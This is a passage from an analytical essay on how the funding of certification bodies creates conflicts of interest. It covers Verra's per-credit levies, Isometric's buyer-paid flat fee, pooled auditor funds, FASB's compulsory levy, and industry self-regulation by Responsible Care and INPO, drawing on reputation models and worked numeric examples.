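Some economic theory supports Verra here. *Certification in Concentrated Markets* (Stahl and Strausz, 2012) asks whether buyers or sellers should initiate certification, and concludes that sellers should. A seller who knows that a product is good can signal this by asking for a certificate, whereas a buyer who asks for one is only inspecting the product. But this conclusion assumes all else is equal, and critics object that it isn't, because a seller who chooses the certifier can choose a lenient one.

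Verra's post responded to Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Cynthia Giles, a former official of the US Environmental Protection Agency. In a rejoinder reproduced in REDD-Monitor's *Caveat emptor*, they said that a conflict of interest doesn't go away just because everyone has it. They also argued that Verra's own fees give it a reason not to push auditors to be tougher.

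Franck Gbaguidi attributes over-crediting to poor baselines and methodologies, not to fees. If he is right, a registry could fix its rules and keep its levy. He also told Carbon Pulse that registries would lose credibility if they went on overestimating savings, so many would move towards better credits because "their very existence is at stake". This prediction depends on lost trust harming a registry more than strictness does.

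### When strictness pays

The revenue equation in the previous section covers a single year, in which buyers have no time to learn anything. Over several years, the number of units a standard-setter certifies depends on its reputation as well as its rules. Let N₁ be the number it certifies each year under strict rules, N₂ the larger number under lax rules that buyers still trust, and N₃ the smaller number after someone exposes the laxity. If the laxity lasts T years, the chance of exposure is q, and sales then stay low for D years, a fee of f per unit gives:

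Gain from laxity = f × (N₂ − N₁) × T

Expected loss = q × f × (N₁ − N₃) × D

Strictness pays when the expected loss is larger than the gain:

q > [(N₂ − N₁) × T] ÷ [(N₁ − N₃) × D]

Suppose a standard-setter could earn an extra $6 million a year for three years by relaxing its rules, but would lose $12 million a year for the next five years if someone found out. It would gain $18 million and risk losing $60 million. Ignoring discounting, staying strict pays if the chance of discovery exceeds 18/60, or 30%.

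At Verra's current levy, $6 million is the charge on about 26 million credits. Verra issued 148 million in 2023, according to Bryan, in *Carbon credit standards body defends policies after former director charged with fraud*. An organisation with an income of $30 million would lose two fifths of it if it lost $12 million a year, which is close to the proportion by which Verra's levies fell between 2021 and 2023.

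The fee, f, cancels out of the condition. Doubling the levy doubles both the reward for laxity and the loss after exposure, so the break-even chance of discovery stays at 30%. This supports the defenders' case. The levy rewards a standard-setter for issuing more credits, as critics usually point out, but the standard-setter also loses that income when buyers stop trusting it. A body funded by a guaranteed grant would have no financial reason to be either lax or careful.

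Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, worked out a related condition for a certifier that can take bribes. In this model, sellers arrive one at a time with products whose value to buyers lies anywhere between 0 and 1. A seller can pay a fee, p, for an honest inspection, which costs the certifier c, or can offer a bribe for a top grade. Buyers learn the true quality once they have used the product, and never again trust a certifier that has lied. The certifier stays honest if:

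λ(1 − p) ≤ δ(1 − 2p)(p − c) ÷ (1 − δ)

The left side is the value to the certifier of the most tempting bribe, where λ is the share of the bribe that benefits it. The right side is its future profit from honest work, where δ is the value today of a dollar in the next period. If inspections cost nothing and the whole bribe benefits the certifier, one that charges 0.25 will stay honest only if next period's dollar is worth at least 86 cents today. That minimum rises to 92 cents if it charges 0.10. It is also about 92 cents if the certifier charges 0.25 but splits the market evenly with a rival, because it has half as much future business to lose.

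Reputation therefore works best for a patient certifier with good margins and few competitors. On this reasoning, Verra's dominance of the voluntary market should help keep its standards strict, and critics who hope competition will make it stricter may be disappointed. Its margins count against it, however, because it went from a surplus of $6.2 million in 2022 to a loss of $9.3 million in 2023, according to REDD-Monitor's *Verra records largest ever loss of more than US$9 million*. It therefore had no current profits to protect, though its staff still had jobs to protect.

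The Sarbanes-Oxley Act separated auditing from consulting to make auditors more independent, but Strausz thought it might make them easier to capture, because honest auditors would have less future income to lose. A reform that cut a standard-setter's income could have the same effect. But Strausz's argument for high fees is harder to apply to carbon credits, because the certifier in the model earns its fee by inspecting honestly, while Verra earns its levy on both sound and unsound credits.

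Pollrich and Wagner argue in *Informational opacity and honest certification* that a certifier can also make itself harder to bribe by issuing less precise certificates, because these limit the bribes that sellers can offer. Pass-or-fail forest certificates may therefore be less open to bribery than carbon credits. A sawmill that has passed FSC's audit has little more to gain from a friendly auditor, while a carbon developer gains from every extra tonne credited.

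### Whether anyone finds out

The 30% figure depends on several assumptions, and most of them fit carbon markets poorly. In Strausz's model, buyers always learn what they bought. Trishant Dev of the Centre for Science and Environment in New Delhi told the climate news site Drilled that a customer would notice a shopkeeper selling two kilos of potatoes as five, but that nobody can see an inflated carbon claim. A buyer who retires a worthless credit gets the same certificate as one who retires a good one. Finding out which credits are worthless depends on researchers, journalists and the firms that rate carbon projects.

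It can take them a long time, as it did with Kariba, which ran for twelve years before *The New Yorker* exposed it. If the standard-setter in the example had collected an extra $6 million a year for twelve years, it would have gained $72 million, so laxity would have been profitable even if it was certain to lose $60 million afterwards. Defenders can reply that rating firms such as Renoster now look for over-crediting, so another Kariba might not last as long. That seems plausible for big forest projects, but less so for the hundreds of small ones that journalists are unlikely to visit.

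Even when discovery comes after three years, the gains come before the losses, so a discount rate of 10% raises the break-even chance of discovery from 30% to about 44%. A chief executive who expects to leave after five years would see three years of extra income but only two of the bad years, and so would gain from strictness only if the chance of discovery was above 75%. Managers don't always escape the consequences, however. Antonioli resigned from Verra after press reports, which Verra disputed, that it had endorsed exaggerated forest methodologies.

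Concern for reputation can also make an organisation less candid. Suppose the standard-setter learns in the third year that it has mistakenly been too lenient. If admitting the mistake would cost it $30 million and being exposed by someone else would cost it $60 million, it would save money on average by keeping quiet whenever the chance of exposure was below 50%. *Do reputational concerns lead to reliable ratings?*, a VoxEU column about credit rating agencies, makes the general point that worrying about reputation is not the same as worrying about reliable ratings.

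Exposure also has to drive buyers away. If half of them keep buying because they only want a cheap credit with a respectable name on it, the annual loss in the example falls from $12 million to $6 million, and strictness pays only if the chance of discovery is above 60%. Verra's treatment of Kariba gave such buyers little reason to stop buying, since their existing claims remained valid.

A scandal at one label can also hurt its rivals. The offset market shrank from about $2 billion in 2021 to around $500 million in 2024, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets* (2025). A strict standard-setter that expects to suffer from other labels' scandals has less to gain from avoiding its own. If half the buyers don't care about quality, and rivals' scandals would have driven off half of those who do, laxity costs the standard-setter in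 the example only $3 million a year. Over five years it loses $15 million, less than the $18 million it gained, so it profits from laxity even if discovery is certain. If buyers could tell a strict label apart from the rest, it could avoid the damage from rivals' scandals and might even gain their customers.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top ratings to many securities built from risky American mortgages. They later argued that they would never have been lax on purpose because their reputations were at stake. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) uses a formal model to show that this argument works only if a large enough share of an agency's income comes from sources other than rating complex products. When complex products are a major source of income, there is always some chance that the agency is too lax, and an agency with a good enough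 reputation is certain to inflate its ratings. In support, the paper reports that the proportion of these mortgage securities rated AAA had risen over the previous eight years.

How dangerous Verra's heavy reliance on levies is depends on which carbon credits they come from, because not every credit is a complex product. A meter can measure the methane that a landfill burns, while a forest project has to estimate how many trees would have fallen without it. If Verra earned most of its levies from landfills, a forest scandal would threaten a large and fairly honest business, so Verra would have good reason to be strict about forests. That reason becomes weaker as more of its levies come from forests.

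### Committees, recusal and codes

Besides reputation, standard-setters point to internal rules meant to keep money from influencing decisions. These rules are most effective against payer control. Verra relies on disclosure and recusal, and Rambharos told Bryan that barring developers from its board would be like refusing to have a technology expert on the board while digitising. Gold Standard doesn't let members of its technical committees vote on matters in which they have a conflict of interest. Its *Terms of Reference* (2024) leave members to declare their own conflicts, though colleagues and staff can ask them to abstain. Its *Technical Governance Guiding Principles* also deny funders of new developments undue influence or a casting vote.

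Recusal removes one person from one decision. Even if Ken Newcombe had recused himself every time C-Quest came up, Verra would still have been judging a cookstove methodology written by one of its own directors. Voting rules also can't stop a developer from taking its next project to another registry.

Ballantyne also cited Gold Standard's membership of the ISEAL Alliance, an association of sustainability standards. ISEAL's new code of good practice took effect in March 2024, and independent evaluators have used an updated version that ISEAL (2025) published in September. The code requires a conflict-of-interest policy, a plan for handling threats to impartiality, and voting thresholds that prevent any one group from controlling a standard. These requirements mainly address payer control. Standard-setters must also publish a summary of their income sources, but they can choose which fees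 to charge.

Other safeguards address the volume incentive by giving decisions to people who don't share in the levy. Gold Standard's methodologies are approved by technical committees, usually of six to twelve members, who aren't paid for regular meetings. ACR sends its methodologies to scientists for blind peer review. Both protect the rules for counting tonnes, where a generous decision is worth most to the standard-setter. The protection is incomplete, because Gold Standard may pay committee members for work in separately funded groups and allows project developers to sit on the committees. An unpaid member who works for a developer may have more to gain from a generous methodology than a salaried official would.

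Gold Standard also leaves certification decisions to auditors. Verra, which uses outside auditors too, told the certification firm SustainCERT that having them assess projects and confirm the number of credits makes it possible to eliminate a conflict of interest. The auditor earns nothing from the levy, so this separates the verdict from the standard-setter's income. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, which creates a different conflict. Danny Cullenward told Drilled that auditors only check whether a project has followed the registry's rules, and that their work is "effectively window dressing" when those rules are weak.

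Verra's staff review every audit before it issues credits, and Verra has suspended four auditors who worked on 37 rice projects. That is better evidence of strictness than a written policy, since rejecting credits costs Verra money. But these reviews don't remove the incentive to issue more credits, because the reviewers work for the organisation that collects the levy.

None of these safeguards makes a standard-setter's budget less dependent on fees. Gold Standard gets about 85% of its funding from certification, and that money pays for its secretariat. The secretariat drafts the agenda for the unpaid committees, helps recruit their members and carries out their decisions.

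## The case for making buyers, pools or the public pay

Recusal and unpaid committees don't change where a standard-setter's money comes from. Ostfeld's report for Transparency International U.S. called for an end to per-credit funding of certifiers, and the group's executive director, Gary Kalman, defended that proposal in ImpactAlpha's *Addressing conflicts of interest in the voluntary carbon market*. A clothing manufacturer has to buy more cloth to make more shirts, but a standard-setter can credit a project with more tonnes at little or no extra cost, so each extra fee is almost pure gain.

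Kalman didn't say who should pay instead. Possibilities include charging the buyers of credits, paying auditors out of a common fund, and legally requiring a whole class of companies to contribute.

### Isometric's flat fee

Isometric, a British company that certifies carbon removal, charges the buyer. Its *Key Registry Concepts* defines an order as a set number of tonnes that a buyer purchases from a supplier, the company that removes the carbon. Isometric logs the order once the buyer has also agreed to its fee. The fee depends on the size of the order, and the buyer owes all of it regardless of how many credits Isometric issues. Isometric pays the auditor from the fee and charges nothing extra for accounts, transfers or retirements.

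Isometric's rate depends on the type of project and the supplier's scale. In the most expensive category, it charges $30 a tonne for the smallest suppliers and $3 for those with more than 500,000 credits a year. Rates range from $10 to $3 in a second category and from $5 to $2 in the cheapest.

Suppose a buyer orders 10,000 tonnes from a small supplier in the $10 category, but Isometric can verify only 7,000. The table compares Isometric's fee with a levy on each credit issued, first at Verra's rate of 23 cents and then at Isometric's own price.

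| Basis of the charge | Income if all 10,000 tonnes pass | Income if 7,000 pass | Cost of being strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 per tonne ordered (Isometric) | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| 23 cents per credit issued | $2,300 | $1,610 | $690 |
| $10 per credit issued (imaginary) | $100,000 | $70,000 | $30,000 |

The first two rows cover different services, because Verra's developers pay their auditors separately. Verra would also lose about $300 in transfer and retirement fees on the 3,000 missing credits, assuming each would change hands four or five times, which S&P Global reports is usual. The last row suggests that Isometric needed a flat fee more than Verra did. At Isometric's prices, a charge per credit would earn it $10 for every doubtful tonne it credited, over forty times what Verra earns from its levy.

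The $1,610 in the table assumes an auditor finds the shortfall before the developer submits a claim. If Verra's own reviewers found it, Verra would still collect $2,300, because it now charges for the tonnes claimed. Isometric's fee is the same in both cases, because the buyer agreed to it before anyone had measured anything.

Isometric describes the fee as valuable insurance. Under the usual contract for future removals, the buyer pays the supplier only for delivered credits. If credits cost $200 each, the buyer in the example spends $30,000 certifying tonnes that are never delivered, but avoids paying $600,000 for them. A buyer who cares whether the carbon has left the atmosphere should be happy with that.

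Isometric has also answered two common objections. The first, which Verra raises too, is that companies pay their own financial auditors. Isometric replies that governments regulate financial auditing heavily and don't regulate the voluntary carbon market at all. The second is that suppliers pass their costs on to buyers anyway, so it makes no difference who pays the registry. Isometric replies that decades of evidence show people respond to financial incentives. A more direct answer is that a supplier who hires the registry can still threaten to hire a more lenient one, even if buyers bear the cost.

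### Orders, forecasts and new rules

In *Open Sourcing CDR*, Isometric's chief executive, Eamon Jubbawy (2025), wrote that "for any given order" the company can't earn more by issuing more credits. That qualification matters because Isometric's income still grows with the number and size of its orders. A supplier that delivers all 10,000 tonnes will find it easier to sell the next 10,000 than one that delivers 7,000, and Isometric collects another $100,000 if that sale goes through. Leniency could therefore still increase Isometric's income, although the gain would come later and be less certain than under a levy.

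Orders also depend on forecasts. When Isometric consulted the public on its first standard in late 2023, one respondent warned that a flat fee would encourage suppliers to overestimate their deliveries, because the same fee might look like 15% of a modest expected delivery but only 5% of a large one. Isometric replied that its price reflects the effort of measuring each type of project, which doesn't answer the objection. Its later price list comes closer to answering it, because a supplier that doubles its forecast now also doubles the buyer's fee.

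But under that price list Isometric earns $30,000 more on an order for 10,000 tonnes than on one for 7,000, even if the supplier can deliver only 7,000. It has no financial reason to warn a buyer that a forecast is too optimistic. Optimistic forecasts should do less damage than over-crediting, since nobody receives credits for the undelivered tonnes and the buyer has a reason to question the forecast.

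The discounts make the price depend on issuance again, because Isometric sets each supplier's rate by the number of credits it issued to that supplier in the previous calendar year. In the $10 category, buyers pay $9 if their supplier received 26,000 credits last year, but not if it received 24,000. A count generous enough to earn the discount therefore costs Isometric $10,000 on the next 10,000-tonne order, but the discount gives the supplier another reason to want a generous count.

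Isometric expects buyers to insist on strict standards because their reputations suffer when a credit turns out to be worthless. This reasoning fits some buyers better than others. A company that has promised shareholders 10,000 tonnes of removals this year may be annoyed to receive 7,000, even if all of them are sound.

Large buyers also have more power over Isometric than any single developer has over Verra. Isometric had won contracts for just over 16 million tonnes by the middle of 2026, so one order for a million tonnes would equal about 6% of that total. Frontier, a group of companies that commits in advance to buying carbon removal, decides which registries its suppliers may use. Frontier's *Approved issuers and protocols for offtake* lists criteria that include the quality of the standard, the registry's track record, and whether buyers and suppliers want to work with the registry.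 Because of the last criterion, suppliers keep some influence even when they pay nothing.

A fixed fee, unlike a levy, gives a standard-setter an incentive to skimp on audits. Isometric pays the auditor out of its own income, so it keeps whatever it saves by auditing less thoroughly. But it also publishes the calculations behind its credits, which makes skimping easier to spot.

Charging buyers also doesn't guarantee strict rules. *New accounting rules blur the line between decarbonization and carbon dioxide removal* (Kukla and Chay, 2025) criticised Isometric's rules for projects that add alkaline material to wastewater so that it holds more carbon dioxide. It describes a hypothetical treatment plant that already does this, storing 10 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while producing and transporting the material emits 20 tonnes. A project then switches the plant to a material that still stores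 10 tonnes but emits only 5.

The switch prevents 15 tonnes of emissions, but the plant removes no more carbon than before. On Kukla and Chay's reading, Isometric would still issue five removal credits, because its rules let a project ignore the carbon the old practice removed if that practice emitted more than it stored. If the old material had emitted only 8 tonnes, the same project would earn no credits. Isometric decides case by case how large the old emissions must be for this exception to apply, and its rules for spreading crushed rock on farmland don't allow it.

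The project in the example helps the climate by more than the five tonnes it gets credit for, so the complaint is about selling one kind of benefit as another. Kukla and Chay don't blame Isometric's fee, since Isometric earns nothing extra for those five credits. But rules that admit a new kind of project bring in new orders. Lukas May (2025), in *Pricing at Isometric*, explained that the company spends heavily on writing rules for new technologies and needs later fees to cover the cost. It therefore needs projects that can meet those rules.

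Isometric expanded in 2026 without changing who pays. Its *CORSIA Eligible Emissions Unit Programme Change Notification Form* (2026) told the UN's aviation agency that the company's standard now covers emission reductions as well as removals, starting with landfill methane. Isometric also halved, from 2% to 1%, the share of credits that very-low-risk projects must set aside in case stored carbon escapes. It based the cut on more than three years of data. A supplier with 10,000 credits from such a project can now sell 100 more of them. Isometric earns nothing directly from those 100, but a registry that charged a levy on every credit not set aside would.

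In the same form, Isometric repeated its promise to make up the difference if stored carbon escapes from a project whose credits airlines use under the UN scheme, and the buffer and any insurance fall short. This gives Isometric a stake in its own mistakes. Verra had no comparable obligation for Kariba's excess credits, although Isometric's promise covers only carbon that escapes later, not tonnes that nobody removed.

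In June, *Isometric raises $40M to bring agentic certification to the industrial economy* (Jubbawy, 2026) announced plans to certify products such as green steel and low-carbon fuel, using AI agents to check in hours evidence that used to take months to check. By September, further investment had brought the total to $50 million. The money makes Isometric less dependent on any one buyer for now, but the investors presumably expect many more orders. Isometric's pricing page from about that time calls the charge a certification fee instead of a verification fee and keeps the same rates.

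May admitted that Isometric costs more than other registries for some sizes of deal, so competitors may not copy it voluntarily. In a letter to the US derivatives regulator, Isometric (2024) pointed out that the carbon market's two main quality bodies allow registries to charge suppliers by the credit. It suggested that the regulator have exchanges consider how a registry earns its money before listing contracts based on its credits. Isometric would gain from such a rule, but it has identified someone who could put pressure on other registries.

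### Why buyers may be the wrong people to charge

Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, explain why they prefer charging sellers. They compare two certifiers that always tell the truth, one paid by sellers and the other by buyers. The two differ in what people can learn when nobody asks for a certificate.

Suppose a good product is worth $100 to a buyer and a bad one $20. A good product costs $50 to make, a bad one costs nothing, and a quarter of sellers have good ones. Inspection costs the certifier nothing. If sellers pay, the certifier can charge up to $50. Every seller with a good product buys a certificate, so buyers know that anything without one is bad. At a fee of $50, the certifier earns an average of $12.50 per seller.

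If buyers pay for certification, they cannot infer anything about a product's quality from a missing certificate, and some sellers of bad products will ask a high price and hope that nobody inspects. When the certifier charges buyers $15, the high price is $80 and three quarters of the products offered at that price are good. When it charges $20, the high price falls to $60 and only half are good. Buyers are then less sure what they are getting, so they inspect more often, and the certifier's average income rises from $3.75 to $6.67. The certifier earns most from buyers when a high-priced product is equally likely to be good or bad.

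Isometric's design avoids much of this problem. It verifies every order, so buyers don't decide whether to inspect after seeing a price. A supplier can also advertise that it has agreed to Isometric's rules, even though someone else pays. The paper's warning applies more to a market where buyers order checks only when they are suspicious.

Stahl and Strausz also assume that nobody can corrupt the certifier, which leaves out the risk that Verra's critics care about most. They say that a seller with a bad product would want to bribe the certifier whoever was paying. On credit rating agencies, they conclude that switching to investor fees makes sense only if capture is significantly worse when the issuers of securities pay. The critics believe that it is, and the model can't test that belief. It does show that charging buyers can have a drawback even when everyone is honest.

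Rating agencies switched from charging investors to charging issuers in the 1970s. Stahl and Strausz mention one possible reason, which is that photocopiers let investors share a rating without each paying for it. Isometric protects itself against nonpayment by logging an order only after the buyer agrees to the fee.

They find an exception to their preference for charging sellers. If a subsidy keeps the price of inspection well below its cost, buyers can afford to check some products, and the risk of a check keeps sellers honest. This can take fewer inspections than certifying every good product. Germany's consumer-testing organisation Stiftung Warentest works roughly this way. In 2012 it had €3.5 million in government subsidies and €39.5 million in sales. It used to order test products from manufacturers, but it caught them tampering and now buys from shops. A subsidised carbon tester would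 still need the developer's cooperation, because forest projects aren't sold in shops.

### Sending auditors from a common fund

Under pooled payment, companies still pay for audits but don't choose their auditors. They pay into a fund, and whoever runs the fund assigns and pays the auditors. If a thousand sawmills each paid $5,000, the fund would have $5 million for audits, and an auditor who failed a mill would earn as much as one who passed it. Economists tested a version of this on environmental auditors in Gujarat, India.

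Simon Counsell, a former director of the Rainforest Foundation UK who was involved in founding FSC, wanted FSC to choose auditors instead of the companies being audited. He told the journalist Angeli Mehta that auditors who compete for companies' business win more of it by being lenient. Under his proposal, companies would send all audit requests to FSC, auditors would bid for the work, and FSC would pick the most rigorous. Counsell said FSC called the idea "too difficult and too complicated".

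Choosing the auditors would be difficult. FSC would have to measure rigour, perhaps by sending a second auditor to a sample of mills and comparing the results. If it chose on price instead, auditors would no longer have to please their clients, but they would have a reason to rush. Random assignment would avoid both problems, but it wouldn't reward auditors for good work, and Verra's objection about cost would still apply. Collecting the money looks easier, since FSC could add an audit charge to its annual fee.

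FSC's director general at the time, Kim Carstensen, told Mehta that the existing controls worked, citing more than 3,600 certificates suspended since 2018. The suspensions show that auditors do sometimes act against the companies that pay them, but not how many certificates they should have suspended. Carstensen was also considering limits on how long a company could keep one auditor, and sending foreign auditors, who might be harder to intimidate with lawsuits. Walter Smith, a former auditor with the Rainforest Alliance, had seen large companies threaten legal action to avoid suspension. A common fund wouldn't stop such threats, but it could pay auditors' legal costs.

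Counsell's plan would also give FSC more influence over a decision that affects its own income. FSC would have a financial reason to avoid auditors who fail too many mills, just as the mills do now. An independent body would have to run the fund to prevent that, and the accreditor ASI wouldn't qualify because FSC owns it.

### A levy that companies can't refuse

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body that has written American accounting rules since 1973, once depended on donations. Glenn Cheney, in *No more donations*, explained that accounting firms, companies and a professional institute gave voluntarily, and so could in theory threaten to stop if they disliked a rule. In 2001 the five largest accounting firms gave equal amounts totalling $3.54 million, over half of all contributions, so each supplied more than a tenth. FASB also earned money from its publications,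 so donors had less power than those shares suggest.

Contributions to FASB fell from $6.6 million in 2001 to $5.3 million in 2002. A large part of the drop came from the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, and the professional institute held back about $700,000, partly because FASB had enough in reserve. Cheney didn't report that anyone was punishing FASB, but the fall showed how quickly voluntary income could shrink.

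Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after a series of accounting scandals, listed companies must pay an annual fee towards FASB's budget. The fee is meant to provide "an independent, stable source of funding" (OpenJurist, *15 USC 7219*). FASB stopped accepting contributions at the end of 2002 and drew on its reserves until the new money arrived. Each company's fee depends on its market value. According to CFO Dive, 8,706 companies paid $42.9 million in 2024, an average of about $4,900.

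FASB's budget still depends on fees from the companies that must follow its rules. But a company owes the same fee whether or not it likes a new rule, and FASB earns nothing extra when a company's accounts comply. The levy therefore removes the incentive to pursue volume and the donors' power to withhold money, without requiring money from anyone else.

It gives some of that power to the government. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the companies, reviews FASB's fee every year. When the SEC (2003) recognised FASB under the new law, it asked to be told of planned board appointments and to be able to comment on them, though FASB's parent foundation would make the final choice. CFO.com's *Hewitt* (2007) cited earlier reports that the SEC later held up its budget review until the foundation agreed to give it a more formal role in nominating candidates. Conrad Hewitt,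 the SEC's chief accountant, said the two matters merely coincided. FASB's chairman, Robert Herz, said issues of control had "bothered" him, but accepted that public money brings accountability.

The same law funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors and needs SEC approval for its budget. CFO Dive reported that the SEC cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4% and the fee that funds it by 18.4%, which some observers took as an attempt to limit enforcement. FASB's fee also fell, by 11%, but its total budget barely changed. The fee now covers only a little over half of that $55.3 million budget. Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor at Hofstra University, thought the SEC wanted FASB to "do more with less" and the audit inspectors to "do less with less".

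A similar levy could easily pay for carbon standards. Verra's 2025 revenue, divided among the companies that paid for FASB in 2024, would come to about $3,500 each. Persuading them to pay would be harder, since every listed company has to publish accounts but many never buy a carbon credit. The developers that Verra certifies work all over the world, often beyond the reach of any one country's law. A legislature would also have to decide which of the competing registries to fund. The SEC had already recognised FASB's rules for almost thirty years when Congress created the FASB levy.

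### The designs compared

| Design | Volume incentive | Budget dependence | Payer control | Main cost | Who could impose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers pay by size of order | None on single credits; remains for orders and forecasts | Shifts from developers to buyers | Large buyers can leave or stop approving the registry | Higher prices on some deals; temptation to save on audits | Standard-setters; large buyers; exchanges, if their regulator asked |
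| Common fund pays auditors | Removed for auditors; unchanged for the standard-setter | Unchanged for the standard-setter | Companies can't choose their auditor but can still change schemes | Administration, travel and measuring rigour | Standard-setters, ideally with an independent fund manager |
| Compulsory levy | Removed | Remains, but companies must pay | Moves largely to the government | Political pressure; some payers get no benefit | A legislature |
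| Subsidised testing for buyers | Income rises with sales of test results, not with passes | Shifts to buyers and the government | The government can cut the subsidy | Public money | A government |

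## The case for member dues and grants, and its difficulties

A standard-setter can collect member dues or apply for a grant without involving a legislature, and neither source grows with the number of certificates or credits it issues. In the equation R = F + f × N(s), this money is all in the fixed part, F, and the fee per unit, f, is zero. A body with a $5 million grant has the same income whether it approves ten million tonnes next year or none, so its staff can tighten a generous methodology without having to consider lost fees.

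But F is fixed in the equation, while in practice funders decide each year whether to keep paying it. Suppose 20 companies each pay $500,000 in dues and three of them leave over a new rule. The standard-setter loses $1.5 million, or 15% of its budget. Verra depends far less on any one developer. Dues remove the volume incentive, but they can leave a standard-setter dependent on a few payers, who often also vote and sit on its board. The Frontier Model Forum, with its small membership of AI developers, is an example.

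Grants can bring back the volume incentive. If doubling the certified area raises the chance that a foundation renews a $3 million grant from 50% to 70%, the extra hectares are worth $600,000 in expected funding to the standard-setter, even though nobody pays a fee on them.

### Two industries that policed themselves

The American chemical and nuclear industries each responded to a disaster by setting up and funding a programme to supervise themselves. The chemical industry's programme became a standard example of failed self-regulation, and the nuclear industry's became a standard example of success.

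Responsible Care began in Canada in 1985, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, adopted it in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. Companies promised to follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution, transport and plant safety. They reported on their own progress, and the association, which was funded largely by their dues, was reluctant to expel anyone.

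Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the federal Toxics Release Inventory, to which American plants must report releases of listed chemicals, to follow about 3,600 facilities belonging to some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's releases with what they would expect from a plant of the same size and industry. Members were dirtier than non-members on this measure. Both groups were getting cleaner, but after the programme began the members improved more slowly.

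One explanation is that the label was worth most to companies with a bad reputation, which could join without changing much because nobody would throw them out. The companies report their own figures, so a member that measured its releases more honestly would look worse. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger's *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) reached a similar result with different methods. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants outside the programme.

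The same two economists found a quite different result for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by more than two thirds. That makes sense if companies mainly wanted to prevent another Bhopal. An explosion at one plant brings regulators and protesters to all of them, while a few extra tonnes of solvent in the air may go unnoticed. Dues-paying members had reason to supervise one another where one member's failure would hurt the rest.

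In the 2000s the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, stopped relying on companies' own reports and began requiring outside auditors to certify each member's management system. King and Lenox's data stop in 1996, so they can't be used to judge how well this worked. But members hire and pay the auditors, and the audits check whether a company has procedures for reducing pollution, which it can have and still pollute a lot.

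The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was founded in 1979, the year of the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every utility that runs a nuclear plant in the United States belongs to it and pays dues. Roughly every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers on loan from other utilities visits each plant, watches people work and grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but chief executives learn at private meetings how their plants compare with the others. The grades also affect what a utility pays Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities own together.

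The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant, stands behind INPO. Joseph Rees, whose *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the classic study of INPO, likened the commission to a gorilla in the closet. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure worked only after the commission had acted. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without effect. In 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators were sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the utility's directors that their executives were the problem, and the top managers left.

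It is hard to say how much safer INPO has made nuclear power. American reactors produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. But the government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012), credited electricity deregulation and mergers with raising plants' performance by about 10%. Nobody can compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did, because every operator belongs to INPO. Neither INPO nor the commission caught the large hole that acid had eaten in the reactor's lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio before workers discovered it in 2002.

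Companies paid for both INPO and Responsible Care, so funding can't explain the difference in reputation. INPO sends people to inspect plants, whereas Responsible Care long relied on companies' own reports. A bad grade from INPO costs a utility money, and a utility that ignores it may have to deal with the commission. A chemical company could leave its trade association and go on making chemicals, but a nuclear utility without INPO would have trouble getting insurance. And for many years state regulators let utilities recover their costs from electricity customers, so strict standards cost utilities less than they would have cost a chemical maker with foreign competitors.

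INPO also leaves lobbying to other organisations, while the chemical association both ran Responsible Care and lobbied for its members. In 2011, the commission that investigated BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico urged oil companies to set up a safety institute like INPO. It wanted the institute kept separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), because it considered the API's lobbying incompatible with setting safety standards. But the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety within the API that year.

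### Audit firms and accounting rules

The IFRS Foundation, which oversees the accounting standards used in most countries outside the United States, depends partly on gifts from the large audit firms. Companies that must follow the standards hire these firms to check that their accounts comply. FASB, the foundation's American counterpart, gave up similar donations when Congress created a levy to fund it. No legislature can impose a levy on the whole world, so the foundation relies on voluntary gifts, contributions from individual countries (some of which run their own levies), and sales of publications and licences.

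At least one company asked what it would get for a donation. In 2001 Paul Volcker, who chaired the foundation's trustees, sought $500,000 over five years from the energy company Enron. In an email that came out in a Senate investigation the following year, Enron's auditor asked whether such a commitment would bring any formal or informal access to the rule-making process. The email is evidence that a prospective donor hoped for access, but not that donors got it. Robert Larson and Sara York Kenny traced who was paying in *The Financing of the IASB* (2011), but we can't tell from a list of donors whether a standard would have been stricter without them. The audit firms would have plenty of influence even if they paid nothing, because the people who understand the rules best tend to work for them.

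### Foundations and FSC's early growth

FSC now gets almost nothing from donors, but in the 1990s it needed them badly. *Trading in Credibility*, a critical report by Counsell and Loraas published by the Rainforest Foundation in 2002, describes a letter that four American foundations (Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller Brothers and Wallace) sent to FSC in May 1998. They wanted specific changes before FSC's board decided on a new strategy. One was that "more forest products business leadership ought to be added" to the board. The foundations said they remained eager to help, but only if the planning process came to "a credible conclusion".

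The strategy was a draft by the consultants Coopers and Lybrand, which called for rapid expansion and projected demand for about 100 million cubic metres of certified wood within five years. FSC's members hadn't seen the draft when the foundations commented on it. By 1999 the four had together given FSC about $919,000, more than half of it from MacArthur. In 2001 Ford promised $10 million over five years. FSC's statutes forbade it to accept money with restrictions that would affect its independence, and Counsell and Loraas argue that any grant from a signatory of the letter broke this rule.

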